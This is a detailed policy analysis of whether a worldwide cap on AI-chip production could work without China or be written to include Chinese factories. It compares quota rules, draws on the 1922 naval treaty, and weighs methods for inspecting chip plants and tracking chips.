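Critics of a cap without China argue that it would hold back only the countries that obey it. Scher and colleagues, who want a halt to dangerous AI development, agree that a halt has to cover every country. They estimated in November 2025 that if the United States paused on its own, it "might buy around six months" before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries without worldwide enforcement would last until the next closest developer caught up, probably a couple of years. They list the loss of the American technological lead as a drawback of the treaty they propose, but accept it because they think racing to superintelligence is worse.

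The six-month figure measures how far Chinese developers' AI models were behind the best American ones in late 2025, and it applies if American developers stop training. Under a production cap, American developers could keep training models with the chips they have, plus the new ones the cap allows. Chinese developers would then have to catch up with models that were still improving, using a ninth of the computing power. The six-month estimate is therefore strong evidence against pausing training without China, but much weaker evidence against capping chip production without China. In a plan that does both, the training pause would end the American lead long before the chip cap would.

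Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, is the best-known defender of the view that China must be included. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that he would support a pause if it came with a verifiable global freeze that covered China. China's Foreign Ministry dismissed an earlier warning by Amodei about Chinese leadership in AI as fearmongering, according to The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026). Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it also has a commercial interest in the question.

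Amodei's plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) has the same problem. It calls for companies to slow down, perhaps by a year or two, without giving up the American lead. If the lead is six months, a one-year delay uses it up unless China also slows or the lead grows in the meantime. Amodei would keep the export controls while seeking an agreement with Beijing. The controls may well lengthen the lead in computing power, but they don't stop Chinese developers from learning new methods.

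A cap could also speed up the growth of China's chip industry. With fewer Nvidia chips for sale, customers in other countries might buy Ascends, which would give Huawei more money to expand. ASML and Applied Materials would lose orders from Taiwan and South Korea, giving them more reason to lobby for sales to China. When OPEC cuts production and the price rises, oil producers outside the group likewise earn more and drill more. Nobody has measured how large this effect would be for AI chips. It would probably be small at first, since Huawei cannot meet demand even within China, and larger once memory was no longer scarce.

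Governments would probably abandon the cap before China's chip stock matched the capped world's. If Chinese output doubled every year, it would reach 38 percent of the capped world's after three years. Legislators would see that trend long before the stocks were equal, and firms with idle factories would point it out to them.

### The case for tolerating the gap

The opposing view is that Chinese output is too small to matter for several years, so governments could start a short cap without Beijing and negotiate while it runs. McGuire's figures best support this view, although he was arguing for export controls and did not consider a cap. He calculated that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's output by 2027 would leave it with less than half of Nvidia's computing power. Somala and Bye think Huawei is unlikely to catch up by 2030 (*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, 2026).

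Both forecasts assume that Nvidia keeps growing, so they would be less reliable under a cap. They are a fair guide for the first two years, when China's stock stays at or below 11 percent of everyone else's even if its output doubles annually, but they are useless by the fifth year.

China's chips are also less concentrated than one might assume from the national total. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images to study a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres. The site has about 7 percent of the computing power of Colossus 2, the world's largest site, which is in the United States. Cottier and Bye expect it to stay far behind until at least 2028. Beijing could concentrate China's chips by ordering companies to pool them. Epoch AI notes that leading AI companies do not use most of the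 world's AI computing power, so either country could concentrate its computing power further.

How long a cap could leave China out depends on whether it freezes or halts production elsewhere. If output outside China stayed at its 2026 level, three years looks acceptable, because China's stock of AI chips would rise only from 11 to 15 percent of the stock elsewhere. If output outside China stopped completely, China's stock would pass 15 percent within a year, so the halt would have to end or expand to include China by about then to keep China's relative position as close to today's as the three-year freeze would. Under either cap, governments would also have to maintain their controls on sales of chips and chipmaking tools.

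### How much chips matter to progress

Evidence from Anthropic partly undermines the assumption in the dispute so far that whoever has more computing power makes faster progress in AI. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, published data on its models going back to 2023. He was replying to a proposal from his counterpart at OpenAI that companies agree on common limits to slow AI down. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese account, reports the main finding that algorithmic progress, meaning better methods for building and training models, has been the dominant source of recent gains in capability. Most Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

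China already makes enough chips for training on that scale. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second, and a large training run might achieve 40 percent of that. A run of 10^26 operations would need about 29,000 H100s for 100 days, and China will make the equivalent of 1.1 million in 2026. Training on Ascends is harder than on Nvidia chips, so the real number would be higher, but still a small part of one year's output. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier in future without ever exceeding 10^26 operations in a single run. If so, a shortage of chips will not stop a Chinese company from training a leading model once it knows how.

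This counts against the claim that Chinese output is too small to matter. It also counts against the claim that a chip cap would hand China the lead, since American developers could keep improving their methods on fixed hardware. But Kaplan also calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Developers need huge amounts of it for experiments, generating training data, and reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. A country with nine times as many chips can test many more ideas, so part of the American lead in algorithms probably comes from the lead in chips.

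Nobody has established how large that part is. Kaplan's evidence comes from one company with plenty of computing power, so it can't show what the same researchers would have achieved with a ninth as much. AI systems now do more of the research themselves, which probably makes chips more important, because a company with more chips can run more AI researchers. In September Amodei dated a sharp acceleration of this kind to the summer of 2026.

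*AI 2040* estimates that ten times as much computing power would make an intelligence explosion five times as fast. By that rough estimate, today's ninefold advantage in the stock of computing power would make one about 4.6 times as fast outside China as inside it. After five years of a cap that left China out, with Chinese output doubling every year, it would be only about twice as fast outside China. After five years of a halt instead of a cap, it would be about 1.4 times as fast inside China as outside. The estimate applies to AI systems that can already do AI research, so it is a poor guide to the years before that, and it assumes that each side uses its whole stock.

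Algorithms also spread more easily than chips. Chinese companies can read published papers, hire researchers and train their models on the answers of American models, a practice called distillation. Anthropic wants Washington to disrupt distillation as well as tighten controls on computing power, which implies that it does not expect chip controls to be enough. If methods spread faster, China could do more with its small stock of chips. More of the remaining American advantage would then come from hardware, whose production a cap would limit.

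If a pause is meant to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, China's total computing power may be a better measure than the ratio between the two sides. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the computing power needed for dangerous capabilities may fall over time, so a country could build a dangerous system while still far behind in chips. If Chinese output doubled every year, its factories would add about 11 million H100-equivalents in three years. That would be small beside the stock in other countries, but it is almost a third of all the AI computing power in the world today.

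## How could a cap be written to cover Chinese factories?

Beijing would have to sign any agreement that capped SMIC, Huawei and CXMT. The fullest draft of such an agreement, by Scher and colleagues, is a treaty that would put the United States and China jointly in charge, apply the same production rules to every member's factories, and allow a yearly limit on AI chips. It doesn't specify the limit or how to divide it between countries. Dividing it is the hardest part to write, because China owns about a tenth of the world's AI computing power but makes about a twentieth of each year's new supply.

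### Article VI

Under Article VI of the draft, a new international agency, the Coalition Technical Body, would monitor every factory that makes or could make AI chips. Monitoring would start when a factory begins making logic dies or high-bandwidth memory, and would continue through testing, packaging and assembly until each chip reached a registered data centre. In China this would cover SMIC, CXMT, Huawei's own plants and the packaging firms. Because the article includes factories "potentially producing" AI chips, it would also cover the plants that SMIC describes as 28-nanometre sites.

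If the agency could not track a factory's output, the factory would have to stop making AI chips until the agency could. Sales of finished chips between members would normally go ahead, the opposite of the approach in American export controls on China. The United States and China would both have to approve each sale of chipmaking tools, after weighing the risk that the buyer might divert the tools or leave the agreement. Scher and colleagues treat tools more strictly because an AI chip is useful for only a few years, while a factory can make chips for many. They worry that a country might join, build up a supply chain and then withdraw.

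The yearly limit comes last and is optional. The two governments "may impose limits on total annual production of AI chips". These limits should allow for replacing old chips and for modest growth.

The tool rule might restrict China more than the yearly limit does, because it applies to sales within a country as well as between countries. Read literally, it would require Naura to get Washington's consent to sell an etching machine to SMIC's Ascend line, and Applied Materials to get Beijing's consent to sell one to Intel for AI chips. Another article restricts research into better ways of making AI chips and into more powerful designs. Depending on how the agency applied it, SMIC might have to stay on its current manufacturing process.

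The tool rule has a large gap, though, because the draft lets members trade equipment for making other advanced chips. ASML could sell SMIC an immersion lithography machine for a line making car chips, and SMIC could later use it to print Ascend dies. Negotiators could close the gap by listing machines according to what they can print, regardless of the buyer's stated use. The list would have to include immersion machines, because SMIC has none of the EUV machines that Scher and colleagues name as the lithography equipment to monitor.

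### The two vetoes

A council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. It could adopt a policy only if every member agreed, and any member could overrule the agency.

Either government could therefore prevent a yearly limit from ever starting. The draft does not specify whether a limit, once agreed, lapses at the end of the year. If it lapsed, either government could end the cap by refusing to renew it, whereas if it continued, neither could loosen it alone. The agency's head could tighten rules for thirty days without the council's approval, but only rules on training, research and the size of chip clusters.

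The vetoes also affect the rule that untracked factories must stop. If the agency found SMIC's tracking inadequate, Beijing could try to veto the finding. If the agency found it adequate, Washington could veto that finding and keep SMIC's AI lines closed. Beijing could do the same to any other member's factories. Both governments would have reason to hold back, since the other could retaliate.

A veto makes it easier for China to sign, because Washington could not later impose a lower limit on it. But the agreement could then operate for years without a cap. It would be safer to write the first year's limit into the treaty and keep it in force until both governments agree on a new one.

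### A quota system designed without China

The other proposal with a production cap comes from Al Ramiah and colleagues. Governments would define a high-performance AI chip by its computing density, memory bandwidth or score on standard tests. They would coordinate their quotas through a treaty or a "Chip Producers Alliance", and each would license its own chipmakers to produce a set amount. Governments could adjust the quotas as risks, demand or stockpiles changed. The proposal also cites the American farm law of 1933, which paid farmers to grow less, as a model for compensating chipmakers.

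The paper doesn't include China in its examples of who would set quotas. It mentions China as a country that the Netherlands and the United States have cut off from EUV machines, and as the main absentee from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary group of 42 states that coordinate their export controls. Nothing in the scheme would stop China from joining, but the penalties would need rewriting. A chipmaker that exceeded its quota could lose access to lithography tools, design software or rare earths, but SMIC has already lost access to the best lithography tools, and China is the leading supplier of rare earths.

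### What a replacement rule would allow

The count that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, with 1.12 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips attributed to China, gives a rough idea of what replacement would allow. If a chip lasts five years, owners need to replace a fifth of them each year:

- China: 1.12 million ÷ 5 = 0.22 million chips a year
- Everyone else: 19.08 million ÷ 5 = 3.8 million chips a year

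Huawei alone will make about 1.5 million chips in 2026, so this quota would cut Chinese output by at least 85 percent. Nvidia will make 5.9 million, so output outside China would fall by at least 35 percent. A shorter chip life of three years would raise China's quota to only 0.37 million.

The count of 1.12 million is almost certainly too low to use for setting quotas. By SemiAnalysis's figures, Huawei shipped 1.3 million Ascends in 2024 and 2025, and Chinese companies also own many Nvidia chips. The count may be out of date or leave out some Ascends. Quotas based on it would penalise China for gaps in the data, which would give Beijing a reason to declare its chips.

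The earlier estimates put China's installed stock at about 3.5 million H100-equivalents and everyone else's at 31.5 million. If the annual quota were a fifth of installed stock measured this way, China could make 0.7 million H100-equivalents a year, about a third less than the 1.1 million it makes now. Factories elsewhere could make 6.3 million, nearly three-quarters less than Nvidia's 23 million. A replacement rule would therefore restrict China more than the rest of the world if it counted chips and less if it counted computing power, but China would have to cut its current output either way.

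Dividing the stock by five also overstates how much would need replacing at first, because about 70 percent of the world's AI computing power is less than a year old. If governments allowed a new chip only when an old one reached the age of five, then at the recent growth rate of 3.3 times a year, they would permit replacement of less than 1 percent of the stock in the first year, about 6 percent in the third and 70 percent in the fifth. Factories would close and then have to reopen at full speed. Allowing the same fifth every year would avoid this, but the stock would grow at first.

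### Ways to divide the total

Suppose the two governments agree on a worldwide limit of 7 million H100-equivalents a year, a fifth of the present stock. The next table applies four rules for sharing it between China and everyone else, and compares the result with output in 2026:

| Rule | China's quota (millions) | Change for China | Quota elsewhere (millions) | Change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
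| Equal amounts | 3.5 | Could triple | 3.5 | −85% |
| Shares of present output | 0.3 | −71% | 6.7 | −71% |
| Shares of installed stock | 0.7 | −36% | 6.3 | −73% |
| Convergence over ten years | 0.3, rising to 3.5 | −71%, then growth | 6.7, falling to 3.5 | −71%, then −85% |

Equal quotas would at first limit only the countries outside China. Chinese factories would need nearly two years to fill their quota even if they doubled their output every year. If they could fill it from the start, the two sides would have equal stocks of chips after five years, when the last of today's chips had gone out of use.

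Dividing the cap in proportion to present output would leave China with about 5 percent of new chips for as long as the rule lasted, though it sounds fair because everyone makes the same percentage cut. Dividing it in proportion to installed stock would be better for China because that stock includes imported chips.

Under convergence, quotas would start in proportion to present output and move in yearly steps to equality. In the ten-year version in the table, China's quota would pass its present output during the third year. The two sides' chip stocks would take about fifteen years to become equal, because the last chips made under unequal quotas would retire five years after the quotas met. Washington would therefore keep its lead during the years when it matters most to a pause, and Beijing would have a date for reaching parity. The drawback is that the American side would have to give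 up quota every year, and a future administration might refuse.

Any rule based on past figures needs a base year, and governments that see a limit coming have a reason to raise their figures first. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) warns that states expecting a ban might stockpile computing power. A base year that has already ended, such as 2025, would remove that incentive. If the rule were based on shares of output, using 2025 instead of 2026 would also help China slightly, since McGuire put Huawei's 2025 output at about 5 percent of Nvidia's, a little above its share in 2026.

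### What happened to an earlier unequal ratio

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a well-known precedent for unequal limits on arms. It limited battleship tonnage to 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. Scher and colleagues cite the treaty because it required the naval powers to scrap ships, exchange inventories and tell one another when they replaced a vessel.

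Japan's naval staff had wanted 70 percent of the American tonnage and got 60. The navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, accepted this because the United States could easily have outbuilt Japan without a treaty. He also won a promise that the Americans and British would not fortify most of their bases in the western Pacific. The ratio held for years, although the rivalry moved to cruisers, which the treaty limited in size but not in number. In 1930 a second treaty gave Japan about 70 percent of the American tonnage in several classes of smaller ship, and equality in submarines. Japanese officers who resented the original ratio denounced the new terms too. In December 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice that the 1922 treaty required. Its designers had begun work that year on the *Yamato*, a battleship almost twice as heavy as the treaty allowed.

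Japan had other reasons to leave the treaty, including its quarrel with the League of Nations over its army's seizure of Manchuria in 1931. Still, the ratio gave the treaty's opponents a simple grievance for more than a decade, and partial improvements did not satisfy them. A chip quota based on shares of output or stock would be much more unequal, with China allowed between 5 and 11 percent as much as everyone else. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will not accept any deal that leaves it permanently second. The naval case suggests a weaker conclusion, that a rising power may accept second place for a while if the alternative is a race it would lose. The naval limits lasted until the end of 1936, longer than many proposed pauses would last.

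Some unequal agreements have lasted longer. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to everyone else, yet 191 states have joined and only North Korea has announced its withdrawal. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), Belfield has proposed a Secure Chips Agreement modeled on it. But China is one of the five countries allowed to keep nuclear weapons, so the treaty is better evidence that smaller countries would accept unequal chip rules than that China would.

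### What to count

Negotiators must also choose a unit. Each possible unit would leave Chinese factories a different way to add computing power within their quota:

| Unit | How output could still rise |
|---|---|
| AI chips | Replace the Ascend 950 with the more powerful 960 |
| H100-equivalents | Add faster memory or better links between chips |
| Wafers | Improve the yield |
| Memory stacks | Make more Ascend 950PRs, which use phone-type memory |
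| Tools | Move machines from phone chips to AI chips |

H100-equivalents are the best single measure because they are closest to what a pause is meant to limit. The draft treaty bases them on a score, which is a chip's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 does 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores 15,840. An Ascend 950 does 2,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second, so it scores 8,000, or about half an H100-equivalent.

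Inspectors cannot count H100-equivalents directly, so the quota would need converting into things they can count, such as wafers. The quota of 0.7 million H100-equivalents is equal to 1.4 million Ascend 950s, with two dies each. At a yield of 35 percent, and with 80 percent of chips surviving packaging, SMIC would need about 6,000 wafers a month to make them. If the yield then rose to 50 percent, the same number of wafers would give 1 million H100-equivalents. The wafer limit would therefore have to fall each year as yields rose, or else serve only as a check on reported output.

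By the same calculation, SMIC would still have about 54,000 of its roughly 60,000 advanced wafers a month for other chips. If China left the agreement, SMIC could switch the lines making those chips to AI dies, and finished Ascends would begin to appear about eight months later. Scher and colleagues cite the build-up of spare production capacity as their reason for a yearly limit, but their limit applies to output and would leave that capacity in place. Only a limit on tools, or on the number of lines that can print 7-nanometre-class chips, would reduce it. A limit on tools would also affect chips for phones and cars.

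### Phone chips and ordinary memory

A cap that stopped SMIC from making phone processors would hurt China far more than an AI cap needs to. Under the draft treaty, a chip is advanced if it is made with a 28-nanometre or finer process, and it is an AI chip if its main purpose is AI or if someone could readily adapt it for AI. Scher and colleagues accept that no sharp line separates AI chips from others. They expect inspectors to recognise today's AI chips by their large amounts of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and their special circuits for multiplying matrices. The memory test would miss the Ascend 950PR if that chip's memory is not HBM.

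American export rules offer a better test. Since 2023 they have restricted chips that score 4,800 or more on the treaty's scale, and chips that score 1,600 or more with a density of at least 5.92 points per square millimetre of silicon. The density rule matters because a designer can split a large chip into small ones. Each of the 950's two dies scores about 4,000, so Huawei could sell them separately and stay under 4,800. But each die is about 400 square millimetres, which gives a density of about 10, so it would still count. A phone processor of 137 square millimetres that does 40 trillion 8-bit operations a second scores 320, with a density of about 2.3, so it would fall well outside the cap.

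The cap needs a threshold for a single chip because it would otherwise count phone processors. Forty million such processors would total about 800,000 H100-equivalents, nearly as much as all the Ascends Huawei will make in 2026, but nobody could practically train a large model on them because they are in separate phones. Gaming graphics cards are harder to classify. After the 2023 rules came in, Nvidia cut the performance of its RTX 4090 gaming card to just under the threshold of 4,800 to keep selling it in China. A Chinese designer could do the same under a cap, so the threshold would need regular revision.

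Barnett and colleagues suggest another way to separate the two kinds of chip, by letting factories make only authorised designs. Each design has its own set of masks, the stencils a foundry uses to print the circuit pattern. SMIC could register its masks and make unlimited phone and car chips, while chips made from registered AI designs would count against the quota. Inspectors would need a way to check this without learning Huawei's designs.

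For memory, the cap could count only finished HBM stacks, not ordinary DRAM. If every chip were a 950DT with four stacks, a ceiling of 5.6 million stacks a year would match the quota of 0.7 million H100-equivalents. CXMT will probably make fewer stacks than that in 2027, so the ceiling would probably not restrict it at first but would limit later growth.

### Foreign-owned plants in China

Several foreign companies have chip factories in China. SK Hynix makes DRAM in Wuxi, Samsung makes storage chips in Xi'an, and TSMC makes 16- and 28-nanometre chips in Nanjing. These factories don't make today's leading AI chips, but SK Hynix's DRAM could go into HBM stacks, and Beijing could take over the factories' machines if an agreement collapsed.

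The draft treaty makes each government responsible for everything within its jurisdiction, so these plants would fall under China's obligations, and any AI chips or HBM they made would count against China's quota. This is safer than counting by owner, because the government that controls a site decides what happens there in a crisis. Counting by owner would suit South Korea better, but it would let China host foreign-owned AI factories outside its own limit. Under the territorial rule, the owners would need consent from both Washington and Beijing for any new tools meant for AI chips or HBM.

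### Taiwan

A cap on China would be of little use unless it also covered TSMC's factories in Taiwan. But Beijing claims Taiwan as part of China and would not accept it as an equal party to a treaty. Scher and colleagues propose copying an arrangement from nuclear control. Taiwan is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty but has declared that it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it admits inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States. Taiwan could make a similar declaration about AI chips. Another model is the World Trade Organization, which admitted Taiwan in 2002 as a "separate customs territory".

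The wording of Article VI would need to change. The article normally bars chips and tools from going outside the member states, so if Taiwan did not count as a member, TSMC would be cut off from ASML. If Taiwan counted as part of China, TSMC's output would use up China's quota many times over. Attaching quotas to named factories would avoid both problems, since the text would not have to specify which country each factory belongs to. The 1922 naval treaty similarly listed by name the ships to be scrapped. The chip agreement would also need a rule for what happens to a factory's quota if another government takes control of the factory.

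The greatest difficulty for Taiwan would be Beijing's veto over tools, which would cover every machine TSMC bought for AI chips, including replacements for worn-out ones. Taipei and Washington would be unlikely to accept that. The naval treaty let governments replace old battleships within their tonnage as long as they gave notice. A chip agreement could likewise let any factory replace a machine with one of the same capability without a vote. TSMC and SMIC could then keep their present lines running, but neither could add AI chip capacity unless both governments agreed.

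## Could other countries check what Chinese factories produce?

Other countries could check China's AI chip output fairly well if Beijing allowed inspectors inside SMIC's and CXMT's plants, or at least at the gates. Without Beijing's consent, they could see that a factory exists and is running, but not how many of its wafers become AI chips. Outsiders have no such access now, and their forecasts of Huawei's 2025 output differed by a factor of four.

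The fullest list of checking methods comes from Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They rate a method "high" if it faces no major technical hurdle, and "medium" if it needs some innovation that fewer than 200 experts could probably supply in a year. Barnett and colleagues later rated similar methods on a scale of their own:

| Method | Scher and Thiergart | Barnett and colleagues |
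|---|---|---|
| Spotting new factories | High, under a year | High |
| Finding unregistered factories through intelligence | High, under a year | – |
| Tracking or controlling tools and materials | Medium, 1–3 years | Medium |
| Inspecting factories | High, under a year | Medium |
| Registering chips or tracking shipments | High, under a year | High |

These ratings are optimistic. Scher and Thiergart assume governments as determined as the United States was after the attacks of September 2001, and have low confidence in most of their estimates. Barnett and colleagues use "medium" for anything that still needs significant work to put into practice, which may explain why they rate inspections lower.

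### What outsiders can see

Chip factories are large and take years to build and equip, so satellite photographs can show their construction. Infrared images and electricity records can show whether a plant is running. None of these shows which chips it makes. SMIC's production lines would use about as much power making phone processors as making Ascend AI chips.

Rival states could easily check from outside that a factory had closed. But if a halt covered only AI chips, SMIC's advanced plants would stay open to make chips for phones and cars, and they would look the same from orbit. This weakens Barnett and colleagues' argument that rival states could easily check a complete halt from outside.

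Other countries could also track what Chinese factories buy. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests searching customs records for unusual movements of equipment and raw materials, but notes that a country can defeat this by making its own chips. China already buys much of its chipmaking equipment at home, and customs records would miss those sales. Photoresist is a better clue for now, because Chinese factories import nearly all they use for immersion lithography. Suppliers' sales records would therefore give a rough ceiling on how many exposures those factories can make in a year. But the ceiling would include exposures for memory and ordinary chips, and factories could stock up before an agreement began.

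Insiders can also reveal what factories are doing. They told reporters much of what outsiders know about CXMT's yields and Huawei's plans. Nuclear inspectors have relied on such sources too. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) examines the four countries where the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) investigated what turned out to be secret nuclear sites. In three of them, the investigation began mainly because of tips from national intelligence agencies. The fourth was Iraq, where the agency had special powers after the Gulf War.

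### Inside the factory

Wasil and colleagues propose that inspectors use a plant's floor area or number of lithography machines to work out the most it could produce. They add that an inspector who found EUV machines would know what kind of chips the plant could make. The EUV test does not work in China, where SMIC prints Ascend dies on the same DUV machines that print much older kinds of chip.

The ceiling is also too loose to enforce a quota. SMIC could make about ten times a quota of 0.7 million H100-equivalents a year with its existing machines, so inspectors would have to track the wafers.

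*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) suggests continuous video of the key machines, as at nuclear fuel plants. Baker would add instruments on the machines to measure production independently. Factories already log each wafer's path from machine to machine so that engineers can trace faults. Inspectors could compare those logs with readings from their own instruments and with the plant's purchases of blank wafers and chemicals. To cheat, SMIC would need to falsify all of these records consistently.

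If SMIC registered its masks, inspectors could record when each set entered a machine and so count Ascend wafers without studying the circuits. A camera could provide a simple cross-check, because a wafer of phone processors holds about three times as many dies as a wafer of Ascend 950s. Huawei could reduce this difference by dividing its AI chips into smaller dies, so inspectors would still need to examine a few samples closely.

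Working dies are harder to count than wafers. If SMIC kept reporting its old yield after the yield rose, it could make undeclared Ascend chips from the same number of wafers. Inspectors would have to watch the testing stage, where the factory separates good dies from bad ones, and make sure it destroyed the rejects.

Chipmaking is slow, which helps inspectors. Eight months of production is under way at any time, so Huawei's reported share of SMIC's output comes to as many as 120,000 wafers' worth of dies, more than any factory could hide before a surprise visit. Under the IAEA's stricter agreements, inspectors already at a nuclear site can demand access to other parts of it with two hours' notice.

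### At the factory gate

Monitors can also check a factory without going inside. The main precedent is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. For thirteen years, American monitors watched the gates of a missile plant at Votkinsk, near the Urals, and Soviet and later Russian monitors did the same at a plant in Magna, Utah.

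According to Baker, a team of 30 monitors lived near the Votkinsk plant and guarded its perimeter with a fence and sensors. Anything large enough to contain a banned missile had to leave through one of a few gates, with advance notice. The monitors measured it, weighed it and, if necessary, X-rayed it. X-rays mattered because the plant still made a permitted missile, the SS-25, and one of its stages looked much like a stage of the banned SS-20. The monitors could not enter the plant or the trucks.

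Russia later built a missile that broke the treaty, but only after gate monitoring ended in 2001. Washington first accused Russia of a violation about five years after Russia began developing the missile. Five years after that, according to American officials, Russia had still deployed fewer than 100. The gate monitors had done their job at the plants they watched, and intelligence agencies were responsible for finding a new programme elsewhere.

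Chips are much easier to carry than missiles. The roughly 250,000 working dies Huawei needs to make 100,000 Ascend 950s would weigh less than 200 kilograms. Scher and colleagues cite the INF Treaty as a model but accept that a chip's appearance reveals less than a missile's. Monitors at SMIC's gates would have to open containers, or watch staff pack them and then seal them. Sealing is a familiar technique, and the IAEA has more than 23,000 seals in place at nuclear sites.

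Packaging plants may be better places to count. Every Ascend has to pass through one, and it leaves as a complete chip with its memory attached. Inspectors could compare the number of finished chips with the number of dies received from SMIC and, for chips that use high-bandwidth memory, the number of stacks received from CXMT. Shavit warns that cutting and packaging happen in more places than printing does. He would make the last known holder responsible for any missing wafer or die.

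The staffing is manageable. If China had 20 chip factories, memory plants and packaging lines to watch, monitoring them all with teams the size of those used under the INF Treaty would take 600 people.

### From the gate to the data centre

Once a chip is finished, a serial number can link it to an owner and a place. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose registering each chip where it is made and logging every transfer in a central database. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry and colleagues (2024) propose adding a physical identifier to each chip during production. Scher and Thiergart caution that a determined government could fake ordinary serial numbers, and they expect stronger identifiers to take one to three years.

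Nvidia's chips pass through server builders, distributors and resellers in many countries, which makes following every chip impractical. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) therefore recommends tracing a random sample through contracts, shipping papers and delivery records. Huawei's sales should be simpler to trace because the company builds its own servers and sells mostly within China.

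Baker gives a formula for the size of such a sample. If a register lists N chips and M of them are missing, the number that inspectors must look for to have a probability p of noticing is

n = ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − M/N)

If 10,000 of the 1.5 million Ascends Huawei will make in 2026 disappeared, inspectors would have a 90 percent chance of noticing if they asked to see about 345 chips, chosen at random by serial number. To notice 1,000 missing chips with the same confidence, they would need to check about 3,450. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) likewise concludes that random audits would probably be enough, because training a leading model takes so many chips.

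Sampling can detect chips that are no longer at their registered location, but not chips that were never registered, so the system depends on an honest count at the factory. Sastry and colleagues think it would be difficult to build a factory to make untraced "ghost chips" anywhere near the leading edge. In China, though, the more likely source would be a registered factory that under-reported its output.

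Unregistered chips would be hard to find later. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, because of their large cooling equipment. One automated classifier they cite found every site above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. A site with 100 H100s would fit in a 12-metre shipping container. Ascends use more electricity for the same work, so a hidden Ascend site would be somewhat easier to spot. But 20,000 Ascend 950s, equivalent to 10,000 H100s, would be little more than 1 percent of Huawei's output in 2026.

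### Is production control "technically sufficient"?

Koopmanschap and Barten are more confident. They describe a system in which inspectors track every new AI chip from fabrication to a monitored data centre, governments normally refuse to let chips or chipmaking tools leave the system, and any factory that inspectors cannot track has to stop. They consider this technically sufficient to control new chips today because, as described earlier, there are few key firms and a frontier factory is hard to hide.

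China's supply chain avoids each of the bottlenecks that Koopmanschap and Barten name. SMIC makes chips without EUV machines, CXMT has begun to make high-bandwidth memory, and Chinese firms can do the packaging that they assign to TSMC. China still depends on foreign photoresist and servicing, but cutting those off might not reduce Ascend output for two or three years.

Their argument about secrecy fits China better. A plant that could print millions of Ascend dies a year would need dozens of lithography machines and a large, steady power supply, and intelligence agencies would almost certainly notice it. The risk is that a known factory makes chips it has not declared. McGuire's evidence that SMIC is developing much finer processes at sites it describes as 28-nanometre plants shows how this could happen. Making 100,000 undeclared Ascend 950s a year would take about 430 wafers a month, less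 than 1 percent of SMIC's advanced capacity. That is too little to detect from outside, so checking would require access to the factories.

China's supply chain is also concentrated, which supports Koopmanschap and Barten's view that inspectors could keep track of it. SMIC makes most of the advanced logic dies and CXMT most of the high-bandwidth memory, so inspectors would have few companies to watch, perhaps fewer than in the rest of the world. However, while the US, Taiwanese, South Korean and Dutch governments have leverage over the firms on Koopmanschap and Barten's list, only the Chinese government can order SMIC to stop production.

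Koopmanschap and Barten limit their claim in the same way, assessing only technical feasibility and leaving aside law, commerce and sovereignty. They do not model how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, and they expect secret factories to become feasible if dangerous AI comes to need much less computing power. Scher and colleagues make a more modest claim. They mention China's own chip industry as a caveat and still call monitoring "quite feasible", but in their treaty China is a co-leader that has already agreed to inspections. Production control is probably sufficient if Beijing cooperates, but not otherwise.

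### Secrets on both sides

Inspections would expose things that both governments want to hide. SMIC's yields and recipes are commercial secrets, and Washington could use them to judge how well its export controls are working. Inspectors would also see which foreign machines and spare parts a plant uses, including any that arrived in breach of sanctions, and American officials could use that information to close the supply routes. Tracing the sources of Huawei's dies and memory could uncover dealings like the Sophgo orders. Beijing would probably want a promise that nobody would use inspection findings to enforce sanctions, and Congress would probably object.

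American sanctions complicate inspection. An American inspector, or a camera containing controlled American parts, might need a licence or an exemption under the rules on China's advanced factories.

TSMC and Intel have more to lose from inspections than SMIC does, because their processes are more advanced. China would expect the same access to their plants as Americans had to SMIC's, and a Chinese engineer who saw how TSMC runs its EUV lines would learn things that Chinese firms have spent years trying to find out. Taiwan would be especially reluctant to allow inspections. The plants may also make chips for the armed forces, and knowing a plant's layout would help an enemy sabotage or bomb it.

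Arms control offers partial answers. Under the START I treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, the host country escorted inspectors, controlled their travel and checked their equipment, which the inspectors could then test for tampering. Wasil and colleagues suggest giving inspectors only the access they need to confirm compliance. Instruments in a chip factory could report how many wafers of each registered design had passed through, without revealing the production recipe. Gate monitoring reveals even less, so governments might accept it first.

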